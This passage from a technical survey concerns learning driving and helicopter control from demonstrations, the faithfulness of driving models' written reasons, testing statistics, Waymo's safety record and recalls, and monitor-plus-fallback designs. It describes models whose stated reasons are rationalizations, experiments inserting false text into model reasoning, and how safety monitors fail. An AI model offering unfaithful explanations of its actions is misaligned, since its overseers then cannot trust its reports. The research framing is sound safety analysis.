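Suppose that in all the recordings, every school has speed bumps outside it and there are no bumps anywhere else. The driver slows from 30 to 20 miles per hour at each school. Driving at 30 would save her time worth 0.4 points. Let $b$ be the penalty for crossing bumps at 30 and $s$ the penalty for passing a school at 30. Any weights with $b+s$ greater than 0.4 explain every recording, but they can disagree on other streets:

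| Weights | School with bumps (recorded) | School without bumps | Bumps without a school |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b=1$, $s=0$ | 20 mph | 30 mph | 20 mph |
| $b=0$, $s=1$ | 20 mph | 20 mph | 30 mph |
| $b=0.3$, $s=0.3$ | 20 mph | 30 mph | 30 mph |

Splitting the penalty equally makes the car drive fast on both new streets, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. One recording from either street would narrow down how to split the penalty.

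Other ambiguities remain no matter how many trips the learner sees. In a route model with a separate cost for every road segment, if every street into a junction cost 0.1 less and every street out of it cost 0.1 more, a route through the junction would cost the same as before. All routes that start there would cost 0.1 more, and all routes that end there would cost 0.1 less. Since the possible routes for a trip share the same start and end, their costs would all change by the same amount and their probabilities would stay the same. But a person reading the new costs might conclude that drivers like the streets leading to the junction and dislike the ones leading away.

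The learner must also make an assumption about how well the driver pursues her preferences, and if that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward will be wrong too. Suppose a new bridge would save her five minutes, but she has not heard of it. A learner that assumes she knows every road will infer that she would give up at least five minutes to avoid the bridge. Recording more of her trips will not correct this mistake and will make it look better supported.

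Slow reactions can mislead the learner in the same way. At 14 metres per second, a driver who reacts half a second late starts braking 7 metres later than she meant to. If the learner treats her timing as ideal, it will infer that she is content with the shorter gap. A controller with faster reactions would then leave the same short gap, even though it could brake when she meant to.

### Noise and ignorance

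A fitted variance describes how widely the errors scattered in the recorded data. It does not warn the engineer that conditions have changed. Suppose she fits a single drag coefficient to independent measurements taken at speeds $v_i$, with a noise variance of $\sigma^2$. If the equation has the right form, the variance of a new measurement around the model's prediction at speed $v$ is

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 v^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

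The $\sigma^2$ on the left is the scatter, which more data cannot reduce. The fraction comes from uncertainty about the coefficient and shrinks as measurements accumulate.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared, and all the measurements are taken at 2 metres per second, where drag slows the helicopter by 0.05 metres per second squared. The linear model predicts that drag will slow it by 0.5 metres per second squared at 20 metres per second. The formula gives this prediction a standard deviation of 0.71 with 100 measurements and 0.50 with 10,000. But if drag grows with the square of speed, the true value is 5, so the prediction is too low by 4.5, and the extra measurements make the engineer more confident in it without reducing the error.

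The Stanford flight logs contain an example of a misleading variance. The ground cameras gave a variance with every position estimate, but Abbeel and colleagues warn that it was generally very small and "does not reflect actual accuracy". The system placed the helicopter where the lines of sight from two cameras came closest to meeting. If one camera's recorded position is wrong, the lines can still nearly meet, but in the wrong place.

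When the cameras lost sight of the helicopter, the system set the variance to 1,000. This value showed that the system lacked information, but only because a programmer had anticipated the situation and written a rule for it.

The uncertainty of a Gaussian process, like the one Jackson and colleagues used for a full-size helicopter, typically grows in unfamiliar conditions, but only if the unfamiliar quantity is among its inputs. If airflow is not an input, the model's inputs may be the same whether the helicopter is in still air or in its own disturbed air.

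Fitted variances are still useful in familiar conditions. The Stanford group's state estimates were significantly better with variances learned from flight data than with hand-tuned ones, especially when the helicopter was rotating fast.

### Do the written reasons match the driving?

Some driving networks, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, write a reason before they plan a path. The reason is easy to read, but it may be a rationalization that has little to do with how the network chose the path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that in some designs the text and the path are both produced from the same visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

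Writing out a reason can also improve a network's driving even if the reason doesn't describe how the network decides. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning "functional" if it improves performance and "faithful" if it reflects the actual decision process. They used 200 samples to compare two versions of an Alpamayo model, one of which had received further training by reinforcement learning. The further training often improved the path even when the stated reason stayed the same or got worse. They also argue that the text must agree with the path if the reasoning is faithful, but that agreement alone does not prove the reasoning is faithful.

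*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) reports a clear case of agreement without faithfulness. In every scenario, the ORION model's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold speed was compatible with the car's action at least 74 per cent of the time. The text affected the driving, but its meaning did not seem to matter. When the researchers took text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it throughout another drive, the distance the model planned to cover in three seconds fell by an average of 0.44 metres. Inserting the same words shuffled into nonsense shortened the distance by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

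Alpamayo 1.5, a later model in NVIDIA's series, did respond to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead shortened the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 metres, while an instruction to accelerate lengthened it slightly. When the false report of a car continued throughout a simulated drive, the model had covered 20 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds. The model probably relied less on the simulator's images because they were unlike its training data, so Nguyen and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits.

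*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on recorded driving scenes. It changed the decision in each model's stated reason and measured how much more this moved the path than a harmless paraphrase did. For Alpamayo 1.5, the largest average effect was 0.64 metres, about 19 per cent of the effect of blanking out the cameras. ORION and AutoVLA responded more to missing text or meaningless filler than to a changed decision.

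Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasons and actions weak, but they compare it with the effect of blanking out the cameras, which is a drastic change. The same edit to the reasons moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by an extra 2.1 metres on average. A sideways shift of that size would put part of a car in the next lane. Both studies therefore show that the meaning of the reasons influences Alpamayo 1.5 much more than ORION, although they give different impressions of how strong that influence is.

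Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited paths went in the direction the model stated. AutoVLA's paths did so in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, no better than a coin toss.

That comparison may underrate Alpamayo 1.5, because it classified paths as left or right by the side on which they ended. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a path that ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading, although the model's stated plan was to nudge left. The lane bent to the right, and the car had moved 1.5 metres to the left within it. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about 7 metres apart, so many were probably full turns, which are easier to judge.

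A model's answers to questions about a scene are not a reliable guide to its driving either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about causes. For example, a green light may be the reason a car proceeds, a pedestrian beside the crossing would matter only if he stepped out, and a parked car on the far side may not matter at all. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Accuracy on the questions was uncorrelated with accuracy in predicting paths, though with so few models a weak or moderate correlation would have been hard to detect. The correct answers also depend partly on judgement, since human reviewers had to edit 46 per cent of the causal diagrams a language model drafted.

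### Finding faults in the parts

A component can help an engineer find a fault even if it does not explain the expert's skill. Before the engine-off landings, the Stanford group needed to know whether its model predicted rotor speed correctly, because the helicopter would crash if the controller let the rotor slow too much. They gave the model the recorded velocities and control inputs from a typical descent and compared the simulated rotor speed with the real one. A mismatch would have shown them which equation to examine. They tested the glide separately in long descents, where the controller usually kept the rotor within 30 revolutions per minute of its target.

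Written explanations can serve a similar purpose. Yu and colleagues examined 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5 and rejected 50 as unreliable, mostly because they cited something the camera images did not support. In 26 of the other 100, the planned path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched their explanations.

They then built a program that compares the explanation with the path and accounts for the shape of the lane. Its best version flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. A car that braked at every alarm would usually brake unnecessarily. The program would be more useful to an engineer reviewing recorded plans, who could find seven of the nine unsafe paths by examining only 25 of the 100. However, people had already removed the unreliable explanations by hand. In a separate set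 of 15 unsafe plans, five matched their explanations, so even a perfect comparison of text and path would have missed them.

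## What the evidence can and cannot show about safety

In their 2010 paper, Abbeel and colleagues wrote that their helicopter controller has some formal guarantee of robustness because it inherits the known stability margins of LQR, the feedback method at its core. But the standard analysis does not cover changes in the helicopter's mass, engine or control motors, or in air density, and it leaves out the benefit of replanning in flight. In practice they relied on many successful flights and extensive simulation, after which they judged the controller "nearly as reliable as a human pilot" for most of the manoeuvres. They added that a record of successful flying is also the only guarantee anyone has for a human pilot.

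### Margins that depend on knowing the state

If an LQR controller knows the exact state of a linear system and corrects it continuously, the system stays stable when the controls act at any strength above half of what the model assumes. It also tolerates a phase lag of up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle. For an oscillation that takes one second, that is a delay of about 0.17 seconds.

The helicopter meets none of these conditions exactly. Its dynamics are nonlinear, its controller issues commands only twenty times a second, and an extended Kalman filter estimates its state from noisy measurements. The filter matters most here, because control engineers have known since 1978 that LQR's margins can vanish when a Kalman filter supplies the state. The standard counterexample has only two state variables:

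$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot x_1 &= x_1 + x_2 + w\\
\dot x_2 &= x_2 + m u + w\\
y &= x_1 + v
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $u$ is the control, $w$ a random disturbance, $y$ the measurement and $v$ its noise. The designer assumes that $m$, the strength of the control, is 1. The optimal controller is then $u = -f(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2)$, where $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ are the filter's estimates and $f$ is the feedback gain. The filter has a gain of its own, $d$, which sets how strongly it corrects its estimates after each measurement. For the whole system to be stable, one requirement is that

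$$1 + (1-m)fd > 0 .$$

If the cost weights and noise levels make both gains equal to 10, the requirement becomes $m < 1.01$, and another requirement sets a lower limit of about 0.93. A control that acts 2 per cent more strongly than the designer assumed therefore makes the system unstable. With exact measurements of the state, the same feedback gain would keep the system stable for any $m$ above 0.2. The instability arises because the filter uses the assumed strength to predict the effect of each command, and a high-gain controller reacts sharply to the resulting errors.

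Using LQR therefore does not guarantee that the Stanford controller has LQR's margins. This is an inference, and nobody has reported such a fault in the helicopter. The counterexample was also designed to be fragile, and the helicopter's filter works differently, predicting that the accelerations will stay the same apart from noise, without using the control inputs. The helicopter's real margins might be large. Engineers could estimate them by scaling its commands up and down in simulation until it became unstable, though the estimate would only be as good as the simulator.

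Abbeel and colleagues expected the controller to cope with moderate changes to the aircraft by updating its model from new flight data. They compared this to the "feeling out" period a pilot needs after such a change. The comparison is imperfect because the controller would compute its commands as usual in a gale, while a pilot who had only flown in light winds could tell from the trees that the wind was too strong and decline to take off.

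### Twenty-five landings

The helicopter completed all 25 of its engine-off landings without damage. If each landing independently has the same probability $p$ of failure, the probability of 25 successes is $(1-p)^{25}$, which equals 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.11. The landings therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 11 per cent, or one landing in nine.

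Stronger claims need many more landings. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent would take 299 landings in a row without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent would take 2,995.

Even the 11 per cent figure may be too low if the landings were not independent. As an extreme case, suppose the group made them on five days, and each day's weather decided whether all of that day's landings succeeded. There would then be only five independent trials, and the upper limit would rise to 45 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops conservative calculations for assessors who doubt that successive tests are independent, and applies them to cars, treating each mile as a test. The doubt is reasonable because successive miles share the same weather, tyres and software.

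For the helicopter, the 11 per cent limit also applies only to landings that begin as these did, from a similar hover.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

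Measuring the death rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match that rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

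Assessors do not have to start from complete ignorance, though. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used *conservative Bayesian inference*, which combines the miles driven with what an assessor can justify believing beforehand. In its simplest form, the assessor states a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate per mile is no higher than some low value $\epsilon$. The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. After $n$ miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than the required limit $b$ is at least

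$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-bn}} .$$

An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car has a death rate a tenth of the human rate needs about 76 million miles without a death to reach 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent confidence needs 300 million miles, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

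So most of the saving comes from the initial 90 per cent, and somebody has to justify that number with evidence other than road miles. Zhao and colleagues expect the method to help if a vehicle's design gives strong reasons to expect safety before testing. A large driving network that engineers can test only as a whole gives few such reasons. A simple program that checks the network's plans could give more, because engineers can analyse it separately.

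### The driverless record so far

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
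| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The serious-injury figures correspond to about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. A 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of 3 extends to about 9, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The total distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not complete their test, which also requires no deaths. Waymo's published comparison does not count deaths separately, and the company says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. The national death rate includes motorcycles, lorries and freeways, so it is the wrong standard for robotaxis on city streets.

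Waymo's human benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of the distance driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties. Analysts gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, since crash rates vary within a city. They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. An automated fleet's record resembles that of one driver, so comparing it with total crashes per mile would make the fleet look about twice as bad as it is.

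People do not report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The benchmark for all injuries corrects for this by assuming that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported. This correction is uncertain, but without it the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74 per cent, rather than 82.

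Empty cars are a harder problem, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside who can be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty automated car. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes in the comparison and 66 per cent of the human ones. Among driverless crashes with a passenger on board, the share was 44 per cent, so occupancy accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. These figures measure how often a crash injures someone, not how many crashes happen per mile. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good reason to think that empty cars explain only part of the reduction in injury crashes.

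The crash reports also need careful interpretation. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Operators tow cars that cannot resume driving by themselves, even after slight damage, so a tow is a poor measure of how severe the crash was. Operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify them and checked its answers against the recorded points of contact. The points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one in 26 crashes, but the model concluded this from the descriptions in only 7 of them.

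Using the points of contact, Jang found that automated vehicles in serious rear-end crashes struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas the numbers were equal for human drivers. Sudden braking by the automated vehicles could partly explain this, because it would cause other drivers to run into them, but Jang found no sign of it in how the vehicles were moving at impact. In Waymo's data, rear-end crashes with injuries fell by 48 per cent and intersection crashes by 96 per cent.

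Jang cites some support from outside the company, a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues. It found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Police-reportable crashes include less serious ones, so the figure does not contradict Waymo's larger reductions.

All these comparisons are with the existing mix of human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. They show that the service has had fewer injury crashes than these drivers on the streets it uses, but not that it drives better than a sober, attentive person. They also do not show how much of its safety comes from learning from demonstrations. The crash record covers the whole service, which includes people who can give the car information remotely.

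### When the software changes

The 271.3 million miles come from many versions of Waymo's software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test miles support a claim about a version's reliability only if that version drove them, and that each version needs some road testing of its own.

To show that it was better than the human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), NHTSA said the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week. At that pace, 14 million miles take seven weeks. Driving 275 million miles takes more than two and a half years, so a company that updates its software every month will never drive that far on the current version.

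Waymo pools the versions because dividing the data would leave too few miles per version for a statistical comparison. It presents the pooled record as a check on the procedure it uses to approve each new version before release. This argument is reasonable if the procedure stays the same and new versions have the same kinds of faults as old ones. It gives less assurance about a fault that a particular update introduces.

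Engineers can also look for a trend, as Zhao and colleagues did when they fitted models of improving reliability to 51 months of Waymo's *disengagements*, the occasions when a human driver took over during testing. But disengagements can fall over many updates even if one of those updates made the car worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a better approach from earlier work by others, which gives some weight to miles driven before an update when there are good grounds for believing that the update was an improvement. Someone then has to defend those grounds, as with the 90 per cent confidence above.

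### What a safety case has to cover

Because neither margins nor miles driven are enough to show safety, developers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. A company that wants to argue that its car can handle a flooded road safely has to state the car's *operating domain*, the conditions in which it may drive, including how much rain. The company also has to identify the hazard, show that its training and test data contain enough flooded roads of different kinds, and explain what will stop the car if the learned planner makes a mistake.

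The main standards cover different parts of this argument. ISO 26262, the basic standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software fault. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe it would be, how often the vehicle will be exposed to it, and how easily someone could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development and testing must be.

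A car can also drive into a flood with every component working as designed, because the designers or the training data did not prepare it for deep water. ISO 21448 covers these gaps, called *functional insufficiencies*. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to components that use artificial intelligence. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard requires. UL 4600 gives assessors a structure for examining the evidence in a safety case. Salako and Muhammad described these different roles in 2026.

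UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, sets approval requirements for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning in aircraft that calls for applicants to define the operating domain and justify their training data. This guidance was written for systems that assist or work with people, so it would not apply to a fully autonomous helicopter.

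Demonstrations are weak evidence for several of these steps because they contain few near-crashes. In the 5.6 million miles of the Waymo scaling study, a situation that arises once per million miles would appear about five or six times, too few to cover night, rain and different road layouts. A situation that arises once per 10 million miles would have a 57 per cent chance of not appearing at all.

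The recordings also contain the experts' own violations. If drivers roll through a certain stop sign on 30 per cent of their trips, a model that accurately reproduces their behaviour will do so at about the same rate, and its prediction error will still be low. Engineers can filter out violations they know how to detect, or add a fixed rule, as the parking researchers did for collisions, but both methods rely on the engineers' standard of safe driving rather than one learned from the data.

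### A monitor with a backup controller

A separate program can limit what a learned planner does by rejecting its plans. In the arrangement that Salako and Muhammad describe, a *doer* proposes a movement, a *checker* decides whether to allow it, and a *fallback* controller takes over if the checker rejects it, for instance by bringing the car to a safe stop. The checker can be much simpler than the doer because it only has to recognise a dangerous path rather than find a good one.

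Suppose the checker requires that the car can always stop before the nearest obstacle. At 14 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs

$$14 \times 0.3 + \frac{14^2}{2\times 7} = 18.2 \text{ metres}.$$

If the perception system places a stationary lorry 25 metres ahead, the checker allows the car to continue. If the lorry is really 16 metres away, the car will still hit it at about 5.5 metres per second, even if the fallback brakes immediately. The crash happens because the distance is wrong, even though the checker's rule and arithmetic are correct. The powered-chair planner described earlier drove into cones for the same reason.

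Sharing sensors also weakens the statistical case for a checker. Suppose the doer proposes something dangerous once in 10,000 decisions, and the checker misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000. If their errors are independent, a dangerous movement gets through once in 10 million decisions. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the dangerous proposals come from a perception error that both programs make, so the checker misses all of them. Dangerous movements then get through about eleven times as often, and improving the checker's rules would hardly help. The checker needs different sensors, or at least a different way of interpreting the data from the shared ones.

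A safety pilot monitored the Stanford helicopter by watching it directly, so errors in the ground cameras or the Kalman filter could not affect what he saw. He was also a capable backup. Replacing him with an automatic system would be difficult during aerobatics, because a helicopter that is upside down and falling cannot simply stop. The automatic monitor would have to intervene while the backup controller could still recover the aircraft, and timing this correctly requires a reliable model of the recovery.

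Monitors are also difficult to test. Engineers can see what happens after a monitor lets the car continue, but when it brakes, they cannot observe what would have happened otherwise, and a safe outcome does not prove that the braking was necessary. They have to simulate the alternative, including how other drivers would have reacted, so part of the evidence about the monitor depends on a traffic model.

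The type of error matters as well as the number. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and is right 99.992 per cent of the time, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. But if only 100 of the proposals were dangerous, it missed 2 per cent of them. If the log recorded four errors but not their type, the number of missed dangers could be anywhere from zero to four. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to use such incomplete logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

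Some recent incidents suggest where a monitor would help. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might detect standing water and slow down but fail to stop (Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026)). An independent rule against entering deep water might have prevented this, since the cars could already detect the water. In January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026)). A monitor cannot react to a child the sensors cannot detect, but it could make the car pass such places more slowly. Federal investigators are still examining the collision.

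### School buses and closed freeway lanes

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was still in the road. Waymo said a software fault had contributed and announced a recall in December. It reported no injuries.

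Waymo finished updating the fleet in November 2025, but the violations continued. A year later, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the known incidents had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

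Although most of the incidents occurred after the update, it may still have had an effect. If it halved the chance of a violation at each bus but the cars met three times as many buses, violations would still rise by half. Investigators would need to know how many buses the cars met before and after the update. The later incidents do prove that the update did not remove the fault. To show that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 now ends in a violation, Waymo would need 2,995 encounters in a row without one, the same number as for the landings.

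The published accounts do not show that imitation caused the violations. Human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, so a model could have learned this from them. But NHTSA describes cars that slowed or stopped before driving on. This could equally happen because a car lost track of the bus's signals or followed a badly written rule about when to proceed. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the inquiry aims in part to identify the causes.

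The bus incidents barely affect Waymo's crash statistics, because passing a bus illegally usually injures nobody. The injury rate can therefore be low even if the cars have a fault that could kill a child. The statistical comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Motor1 reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones.

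In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after a series of such incidents, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country. It then issued a new recall over closed freeway lanes and was still developing a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Waymo said that nobody had been hurt in these incidents either. It is again unclear from the accounts whether the fault lay in learned behaviour, the maps, the sensors or a written rule. Excluding freeways from the operating domain removes the hazard until Waymo has a remedy, whether or not anyone knows the cause.
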